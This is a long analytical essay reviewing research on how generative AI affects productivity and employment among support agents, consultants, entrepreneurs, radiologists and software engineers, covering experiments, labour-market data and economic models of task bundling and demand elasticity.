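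The two rating effects may be overestimated. Some agents land in the bottom or top fifth by luck, so both groups' ratings should move towards the average even without the assistant. Comparing them with agents in the same fifth who lacked the assistant would correct for this. But bottom-fifth agents with the assistant gained 0.80 points in total, almost exactly the estimated effect, which would mean that similar agents without it did not improve at all. The results on speed are more reliable, because Ni and colleagues did not sort the agents by speed.

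### Consultants

In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a brief introduction to writing prompts. The HBS AI Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the figures from the published version of the study.

One assignment was to develop a new product and plan how to market it. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks than those without it and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier test improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

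The other assignment was a brand strategy case, in which consultants had to combine spreadsheet data with clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews. Consultants without AI reached the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the introduction. The share of wrong answers was therefore nearly twice as high with GPT-4 alone, and more than two and a half times as high with GPT-4 and the introduction. Perhaps the introduction taught people how to get a good-looking answer but not how to check it. Because the introduction was short, the result is weak evidence about longer training, but it does show that writing prompts and judging the output are separate skills.

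Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the limits of AI as a "jagged" frontier, because one task can be within AI's abilities while another that seems equally hard to a person is beyond them. The consultants had no obvious way to tell which kind of task they had. Even a good track record would not have settled this because, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, a team's advantage can only be calculated once somebody knows the right answers, so a worker cannot use it to decide whether to trust the AI in the case at hand.

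The researchers chose the case because GPT-4 would find it difficult. Their result shows how much damage a convincing mistake can do, but not how often consultants would encounter one in ordinary work.

### Business owners in Kenya

Running a small business is less well defined than either of the consultants' assignments. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested whether AI advice helps people do it. They gave a randomly chosen half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an assistant built on GPT-4, available through WhatsApp, and gave the rest standard business guides. They then tracked revenues and profits through repeated surveys.

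The AI assistant had no clear average effect on business performance. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done more than 15% better. The difference between the two groups is more certain than the gain among the strong performers.

Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*, weaker performers were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. A price cut can easily reduce profit. If a shop sells an item for 100 shillings that costs it 80, a 10% discount halves the profit on each sale, so the shop must sell twice as many to earn the same profit. Stronger performers adapted the advice to their own businesses. One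 used the assistant to plan for power cuts, and another added gaming accessories to an internet café.

Support agents could usually gain by accepting a suggestion, because the software had learned from people who were good at the same job. Entrepreneurs in Kenya had to pick a few useful ideas out of nearly two dozen, and the assistant knew little about local conditions. The AI largely substituted for the agents' skill but complemented the entrepreneurs' skill. The Sierra Leone tutoring trial, where stronger students gained more, looks more like the Kenyan case, since students also have to decide what to ask and what to do with the answer.

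That distinction is more useful than a general rule about novices and experts. It also suggests that who gains most from AI in an occupation could change. If an assistant could see a shop's accounts and reject its own bad ideas, weak owners might gain most, and being able to judge AI advice would matter less.

### When teams beat the better partner

None of these experiments had the AI do the whole job alone, so they can show whether people work better with AI than without it (augmentation), but not whether the team also does better than the AI alone (synergy).

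The meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. For each result, the researchers compared the human-AI team with whichever partner did better alone, and expressed the difference in standard deviations so that they could combine results from different tasks.

On average, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, that is like dropping from the middle of a group to about the 41st percentile. Teams still did better than people alone.

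Within that average, teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They also did relatively better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, such as whether a review was fake. But few of the experiments involved creative tasks, so the evidence that teams actually gained on them is weaker.

An example shows why it is hard to help a more accurate partner. Suppose a person gets 70 cases out of 100 right and an AI gets 80. Both are right in 60 cases and both are wrong in 10. In the other 30, the AI is right 20 times and the person 10 times. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer scores 80. To do better, the person must choose correctly in more than 20 of the 30 disagreements.

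Now suppose a new model gets 90 right, while the person still gets 70. Both are right in 65 cases and both are wrong in 5. In the other 30, the AI is right 25 times and the person 5 times. To do better than the AI alone, the person has to choose correctly in more than 25 of the 30 disagreements. The required success rate has risen from 67% to 83%, although the person is as good at the task as before.

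This makes the large gains among novices harder to interpret. A novice who copies good suggestions will perform about as well as the AI, which looks like a great success compared with the novice's earlier work. But if the AI could have sent the same replies without the novice, the employer may not need the novice for long. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recognise that firms might respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them, or by developing AI that replaces them.

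### What may have changed with newer models

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so the size of each early effect is a poor guide to the effects of current systems. In the consulting case, for example, a newer model might well find the clue in the interview notes, and the consultants who trusted it would then do better than those who worked alone. But trusting the model would still hurt performance on tasks it gets wrong, particularly if its mistakes are rarer and people check its work less often.

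There is some evidence that better models improve the quality of professional work as well as its speed. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a study of legal work in which o1-preview, an early model designed to reason before answering, significantly improved overall quality on most of the tasks. A tool that drew on a database of legal sources did too. These results do not establish whether weaker or stronger lawyers benefited more.

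The finding that weak workers gain most from AI has held up best in narrow jobs. It appeared in both support experiments, although the Alibaba trial used a model of roughly GPT-4's generation, not a much stronger one. It also appeared in an experiment on professional writing. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review by Stanford economists, reports that ChatGPT saved time for writers of all abilities but improved quality only among the weaker ones. The small loss of quality among the best support agents has also appeared twice.

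The Kenyan result has not been tested as directly, but it is consistent with the start-up experiment in *Mapping AI into Production*, in which firms earned more after seeing how others used AI. In both studies, businesses with access to the same technology got different results depending on how they used it.

Gains across whole occupations were much smaller than 15%, at least at first. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* cites a 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, in which workers reported that chatbots saved them about 2.8% of their working time. Support work suited AI unusually well because it had thousands of recorded conversations about similar problems and a clear measure of success.

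### What happened to call centre jobs

An experiment inside one company cannot show what happens to a whole occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had no data on wages or on how many people the company hired. But customer support was one of the first occupations to use generative AI widely, and employment figures are now available for the years since.

Global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, which the workforce data firm Revelio Labs published in October 2026. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Yet in the Philippines, where most of the agents in the American study worked, the industry association says that contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. The Straits Times reported that figure in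 November 2026 in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*

Higher output per worker can create or destroy jobs, depending on how much more of the service customers buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand (ε), the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose wages are the only cost, they stay the same, and competition forces firms to pass on all their savings. If output per worker rises by 1%, the same amount of service needs about 1% fewer workers. The price also falls by about 1%, so customers buy ε% more. For small changes, therefore,

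change in jobs = (ε − 1) × change in output per worker.

Jobs increase if ε is above 1 and decrease if it is below 1. For the 15% gain among support agents, the exact figures are:

| Elasticity of demand | Change in service bought | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −13% |
| 0.5 | +7% | −7% |
| 1 | +15% | none |
| 1.5 | +23% | +7% |

In practice the threshold is higher, because firms keep some of the savings and have costs other than wages. If only half of the gain reaches customers as a lower price, ε has to be above about 2 for jobs to increase.

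For customer support, ε is probably low worldwide. People do not have more payroll problems because help has become cheaper to provide. They also usually do not pay for each answer, so the company that sold them the software decides how much support to buy. It might create some extra work by shortening queues or offering chat to customers who previously had only a help page, but there is a limit to how much support anyone wants.

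ε can be much higher for a single country, because its agents can win work from agents elsewhere. AI may have helped the Philippines do this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant improved agents' English, especially outside the United States, and that customers became less likely to ask for a manager. If that made American companies more willing to move support abroad, employment could grow in the Philippines while it shrank worldwide. This would fit Revelio's finding that the decline began in rich countries, though neither set of figures proves it. The Philippine count also covers other outsourced office work and comes from an association with an interest in showing growth.

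The 5.3% decline does not measure the elasticity either. Call centre employment had grown for more than a decade and might have kept growing without AI, so the loss due to AI could be larger than 5.3%. But some of the decline could have other causes, such as companies cutting back on support to save money.

Chatbots that answer customers directly can reduce the need for agents even further. On Alibaba's shopping site, customers talk to a chatbot first and reach a person only if it fails. Suppose a chatbot resolves 30% of all enquiries, and an AI assistant lets the remaining agents handle 15% more each. The company then needs 39% fewer agents for the same number of enquiries, and enquiries would have to rise by 64% to keep everyone employed. The reduction would be smaller if the enquiries left for people were harder and took longer.

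The two kinds of AI could also have opposite effects on pay. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, a chatbot that answers the easy questions should raise the wages of the agents who stay, while an assistant that gives agents expert answers should lower them. In American payroll data cited by SIEPR, employment of young customer service workers has fallen since 2022, while employment of older ones has held up. This is consistent with chatbots taking the easy questions, but there could be other causes.

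Experienced agents may lose income even if they keep their jobs. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. If the company raised its targets because novices had become faster, top agents whose output had not changed would earn less. In the middle-income countries it studied, Revelio found that half of the agents who left moved into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

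## Radiologists after the 2016 forecast

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. Much of their work is finding patterns in digital images, so people have long treated the profession as an early test of what AI does to skilled jobs. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes him as saying, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten.

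The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, divides the remark into a prediction and a prescription. Hinton predicted that machines would take over the diagnosis of images, a subject he knew as well as anyone. His advice to stop training radiologists also depended on things he knew much less about: how they spend the rest of their day, how many scans patients would want and what the law would allow.

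### Ten years on

Companies have since produced many AI products for medical imaging. In November 2026, Chicago Booth Review reported that the American College of Radiology listed more than 500 products cleared by the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, gave a higher figure of over 700 in 2025, about three quarters of all medical AI devices.

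Radiologists did well over the same period. According to Mousa, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were also at a record high. Radiology was the second-best-paid medical specialty, with average pay of $520,000, 48% higher than in 2015. American consumer prices rose by roughly 35% over those years, so real pay rose by only about a tenth if the 48% is not adjusted for inflation. Some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

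According to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), the San Francisco Bay Area also has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than is normal for a labour market of its size. Technologists operate the scanners, and software that reads images cannot position a patient. Cheaper reading should therefore increase the demand for technologists, so their shortage is weak evidence about the doctors whose work the software can do.

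The decade has been a test of rather limited AI. Most products look for one condition in one type of image, and stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of them. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used any AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had started trying or using AI reported a high degree of success. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, explains that detection software can slow radiologists down because they must work out which of its findings are false.

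### Good advice that did not help

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested what happens when doctors use an AI that is better than most of them. They studied 227 professional radiologists, most of whom they recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether each condition needed treatment or follow-up.

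The radiologists assessed patients from the X-ray alone, or from the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. Some radiologists assessed every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget what they had seen.

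Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a patient with a condition is given a higher probability of having it than a patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' scored 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions contained information that the AI's lacked.

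Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although it moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Since the AI alone was more accurate than most of them, the typical radiologist would have done better to copy its answer. In the terms used earlier, augmentation was about zero and synergy was probably negative.

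The average stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when they were uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explain this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both drew on the same image.

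Some invented numbers show how the mistakes interact. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Taken by itself, the AI's warning would multiply the odds by 4. But the AI is reacting mostly to the same shadow, which the radiologist has already considered, so the warning should multiply the odds by perhaps 1.5, which gives 27%. A radiologist who treats the warning as independent evidence arrives at 50%. One who also gives it half weight multiplies the odds by 2, the square root of 4, and arrives at 33%, which is still too high.

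Advice that radiologists only underweight does no harm, because it still moves them in the right direction, though not far enough. But counting the same evidence twice can carry them past the right answer. The researchers therefore concluded that a hospital should give most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. They also calculated that many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists combined the information correctly, so better training might help a lot.

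Their AI is a 2019 model that used only X-rays. A newer system that also read the clinical notes would take away much of what the radiologists contributed. AI advice may already be reducing that contribution. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, an INSEAD working paper, reports that radiologists who saw AI predictions made less use of the patient's history. Some reduction is reasonable, because a better reading of the image leaves less for the history to add, but the actual reduction was about 2.6 times the reasonable amount. It did the most damage in cases where the history should have mattered most. Agarwal and colleagues found no such effect on average, though an average could easily miss a problem confined to certain cases.

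### AI in a working hospital

Radiologists in an experiment have little time to get used to the software. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, and 12% by the second year. The number of scans rose by 16% and each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, while the speed of diagnosis and patient mortality stayed about the same.

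If the two increases cover the same period, roughly 40% fewer radiologists were reading these scans in a typical month. The others may have moved to different scans, so this need not mean that anyone lost a job. It suggests that the hospitals used the tool to reorganise which radiologists read which scans.

The drop in rejections could mean either that the radiologists learned when to trust the AI or that they stopped checking it so carefully. Stable mortality is reassuring, but modest changes in accuracy might not measurably affect it.

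Excessive trust has caused problems before. Mousa describes a 2004 trial in which breast specialists read mammograms with prompts from an early computer-aided detection program and found barely half of the cancers. Another group read the same films without the program and found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the program had missed, possibly because the absence of a prompt reassured the specialists. Doctors can therefore give a machine too much weight in one setting and too little in another, and telling them in general to trust AI more, or less, would not fix both problems.

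### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Even an AI that reads scans better by itself would not necessarily eliminate the radiologist's job. Hinton has said he misunderstood the job. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he explained that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who was not very fond of people and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent more time supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and checking orders for scans.

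Varied work does not by itself make a job safe. If AI took over all the reading and nothing else changed, those hospitals could have done the same work with 36% fewer radiologists. The job's safety depends on whether an employer can separate the reading from the rest of the work.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) bases its theory of AI and jobs on the cost of separating a job's tasks. In its model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help a person with one of them or do it alone and leave the other to the person. If separating the tasks is cheap, the job is a weak bundle. AI takes over one task, the job shrinks, and employment falls unless customers buy a lot more of the cheaper service. If separating them is costly, the job is a strong bundle. The person stays responsible for both tasks and AI helps the person do the work better, which protects the job and the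 worker's share of the revenue.

In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano gave several reasons why tasks might be hard to separate. They may need close coordination, doing one may teach a person something useful for another, or an employer may only be able to judge the combined result. He counted radiology as a strong bundle, meaning a job whose tasks are hard to separate. For example, a radiologist who has studied a scan can answer a surgeon's questions about it.

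Some evidence suggests that the bundle is weaker than that. The companies in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment already sell scan reading separately from the rest of the job and pay radiologists by the piece. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely, with almost no patient contact, so the 2012 figures may not describe them. Half of American radiologists performed no procedures guided by live images in 2023, up from a third in 2008, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). These procedures are much harder to automate than reading scans. A growing number of radiologists may have jobs like that of Hinton's student.

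Garicano sees this kind of separation as a bigger threat to workers than automation. If handing work back and forth between people and AI becomes easy, the jobs that remain could be so reduced that many people can do them, at lower pay. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, adds that a job tends to split when the machine has standardised interfaces, meaning that someone who did not do the earlier work can use its output. He also shows that protecting a bundle of tasks can save the senior job while eliminating the junior one that used to supply the automated task. That is a problem in radiology because nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice the machine's errors, as Wu (2026) points out in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*.

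### The O-ring model

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, give a different reason why losing tasks can make a worker more valuable. They start from a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, output equals the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, so one task done badly spoils the whole, and doing one task better makes all the others worth more.

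Suppose a worker has one hour to divide among a job's three tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Without a machine, the worker does best to spend a third of an hour on each, and output is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or about 0.037. Now suppose a free machine can do any of the tasks at quality 0.5.

| Tasks done by the machine | Tasks done by the worker | Output |
|---|---|---|
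| None | Three, at quality 0.33 each | 0.037 |
| One, at 0.5 | Two, at 0.5 each | 0.125 |
| Two, at 0.5 each | One, at 1 | 0.25 |
| Three, at 0.5 each | None | 0.125 |

Each task the machine takes over gives the worker more time for the rest. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and it can make even a poor machine worth using. A machine with a quality of 0.2 would do its task worse than the unaided worker did, but giving it one task would still raise output to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

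When the machine does all three tasks, output falls back to 0.125. A worker who spends the whole hour on the last task does it at quality 1, so the firm should keep the worker until the machine can do that task at a quality above 1, not just better than the worker did it in a third of an hour.

If the machine can do two of this job's three tasks, a simple exposure score for the job is 67%, but output per worker in the model rises to almost seven times its old level. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way.

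That conclusion requires some growth in demand. If customers wanted no more output than before, the firm could cut 85% of its workers, more than the 67% score suggests. The O-ring model explains why each worker who stays is worth more, but how many stay depends on the elasticity of demand, as it does for call centre agents.

The worker's contribution also changes as the machine improves. When the machine's quality is 0.5, the two together produce 0.25 and the machine alone produces 0.125, so the worker adds 0.125. At 0.9, they produce 0.81 together and the machine alone produces 0.729, so the worker adds only 0.081. The worker's contribution peaks at 0.148, when the machine's quality is two thirds, then falls toward zero as quality approaches 1. The worker's skill stays the same throughout, and total output keeps rising. Something similar happened to chess players as engines improved.

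A reader of Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* took its model as a warning that workers would become more and more valuable until they suddenly lost that value. Imas argues that employers have the most to gain from automating jobs with few tasks, because automating the last task saves the whole wage. A radiologist who only reads scans is therefore more exposed than one who also treats patients.

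The model probably doesn't fit radiology exactly. It assumes that workers spend the time they save on doing their remaining tasks better. In the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, each radiologist read many more scans, so at least some of the saved time probably went into reading more scans.

### Which barriers would survive better AI

Demand for scans has grown, partly because populations are ageing and partly because faster imaging is used more. Hinton now gives this growth as the first reason his forecast failed. Mousa describes an earlier example from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Across the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa reports no layoffs of radiologists.

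The population will keep ageing however good AI becomes, and cheaper scans should still attract more patients. But extra scans create work for radiologists only as long as each scan needs a radiologist. Hinton expects many more scans, with AI reading nearly all of them and radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases. Higher demand would then protect only the parts of the job other than reading scans.

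Of the barriers, better AI would most directly remove the technical weakness of current tools. Their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points outside the hospitals that supplied their data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

Licensing would take longer to change. The FDA lets makers of assistive software show that it matches products already on sale, but makers of software that works without a doctor must also prove that it will reject any image it cannot handle. IDx-DR, which screens diabetics for eye disease, is one of the few products to have met this requirement. It accepts only adults not already diagnosed with the disease and rejects poor photographs. Better AI would pass these tests more easily, although a developer that retrains a model currently needs new approval.

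Some hospital managers think the rules are already the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. Seth, in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, replies that nobody has settled who would be responsible for mistakes, and that radiologists' salaries are less than 1% of hospital operating costs. Both men have a stake in the answer, since Katz has a budget to balance and Seth is a radiologist at a company that sells AI to radiologists.

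Liability would remain a partial obstacle to using programs without a doctor's review, even if the programs became more accurate. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and many insurers cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed because they worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. A more accurate program would make fewer mistakes, but it would still repeat them across many patients. However, the maker of IDx-DR already compensates clinics for errors when they use the product as directed, and other companies could do the same once they trusted their software enough.

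Payment rules depend least on how good the AI is. In 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying radiologists $7 more per screening if they used computer-aided mammography. By 2010 they used it for about 74% of mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports the data firm MedScout's finding that reimbursement still determines which imaging AI becomes widely used. The firm also found that hospitals were buying AI to increase capacity rather than replace radiologists, as one would expect during a shortage.

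A rule could keep radiologists employed after AI had become better than them at reading images, but a change in the rule could quickly remove that protection. Discussing frightening results with patients and deciding with surgeons what to do about them will probably remain radiologists' work for longer, but only some radiologists spend much time on either.

Gans seems to draw too strong a conclusion from the profession's survival. Because radiologists looked so vulnerable, Gans treats it as good evidence that AI will not displace people elsewhere. But most of the AI radiologists have faced could look for only one condition at a time, and licensing, insurance and payment rules all favoured keeping a doctor involved. Software developers have used far more general AI, and in most cases no law requires a person to sign their work.

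## Software engineers working with coding agents

In a February 2026 interview with the New York Times, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that software was already in its centaur phase, the period in which a person working with a machine does better than either alone. He thought demand for software engineers might rise during this phase, but that the phase might be very brief. Anthropic sells its AI model Claude to programmers, so Amodei observes the change directly and also profits from it.

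Amodei said the centaur phase in chess lasted 15 to 20 years. If it began with the 1998 match in León, it would have ended between 2013 and 2018. That is about right for correspondence chess but probably too long for ninety-minute games.

### From a slowdown to a probable speedup

Early chatbots gave programmers short pieces of code to copy. A coding agent can edit whole files, run the program and correct its own mistakes, sometimes for hours. The best-known trial of AI in programming took place before most developers worked this way.

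METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran that trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to speed them up, as Fortune reported, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

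The tools have changed so much since then that the 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more, because many newer measurements rely on self-reports.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
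|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates point to a speedup, but neither rules out a slowdown. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Others took part but withheld certain tasks, as 30% to 50% of the developers told METR they had done. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to take part.

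One developer avoided submitting tasks to the trial that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. As a made-up example, suppose a developer has nine ordinary tasks that take 5 hours each without AI and 4.8 hours with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 45.2, a saving of 30%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 4%.

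METR could randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from picking their tasks, but even fewer of the keenest AI users would sign up. Shorter trials with higher pay might work better. Most experiments in other occupations didn't measure how well the AI performed alone, and in software it is also becoming hard to measure how well people perform alone.

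### Surveys, transcripts and company records

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Both answers can be right. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but nobody would have bothered to build it without AI.

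Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, but METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group at that time. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

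Work records don't rely on memory, but somebody has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) used a language model to make this estimate for 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Epoch AI, a research group, used the same approach on 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced more than an engineer could have done unaided in 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats this as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

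A whole company can speed up much less than its programmers do. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining research and development at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

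Arithmetic explains part of the gap between programmers and companies. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code, and an agent makes that part ten times faster. The same work now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, so the engineer is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the engineer would be only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it explains why the parts of the job that agents do not speed up come to take most of the engineer's time.

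### What engineers do now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an unusually detailed account of those parts. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. One employee had not personally written any code for about five months.

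Engineers still specify what they want. At Anthropic, new employees used to start with tasks that someone else had defined, such as repairing a broken button. With experience they received goals, such as finding out why a network was slow, and the most senior people decided which problems were worth solving. Claude can now start from a goal and work out the method. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of computing jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude found the one setting responsible in about two hours, a search that would normally have taken two or three days.

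Agents can delegate hours of work to other agents, and an engineer may have several agents running at once. Some developers in METR's second trial worked on something else while an agent was busy, and then could not say how long either task had taken them.

Reviewing all this code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company now uses a second, automated Claude to check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. When tested on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that had caused failures of the claude.ai website.

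Somebody has to take responsibility for the code, which is harder when they have not written it or even read much of it. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years, which is too much for anyone to check line by line in a month. Another employee described days "where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

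METR's trials don't show whether a person still improves on what the agent would do alone, because none of them scored the agents alone. Anthropic came closer with a test of judgement. It took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

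A team that always knew whose suggestion to follow would therefore do better than either partner alone, which is what a centaur phase requires. But Anthropic sorted the moments in hindsight, and an engineer in the middle of a session doesn't know which kind of moment it is, just as people trying to spot fake hotel reviews didn't know when to overrule the machine. The judge was also a version of Claude, so it might be biased toward the kinds of suggestions the models make.

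### Whether experience helps

METR's trials cannot show whether experienced engineers gain more from agents than beginners do, because METR recruited experienced people. The developers in its second trial had a median of ten years' experience. The survey respondents had been programming for twelve years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months. Respondents with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. Krakowski and colleagues similarly found that experience with engines mattered in centaur chess, while chess rating did not. But the survey result could also arise because people who benefit from a tool are more likely to keep using it.

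The experiments with support agents and Kenyan entrepreneurs suggest that how much AI helps less skilled people depends on whether they can simply accept its suggestions or have to judge them. Programming includes both kinds of work. A beginner who accepts everything an agent writes can now produce a small working program, which may be a huge gain over producing nothing. In a large system, somebody has to notice when code passes its tests but will cause problems elsewhere, and beginners are less likely to know what to look for.

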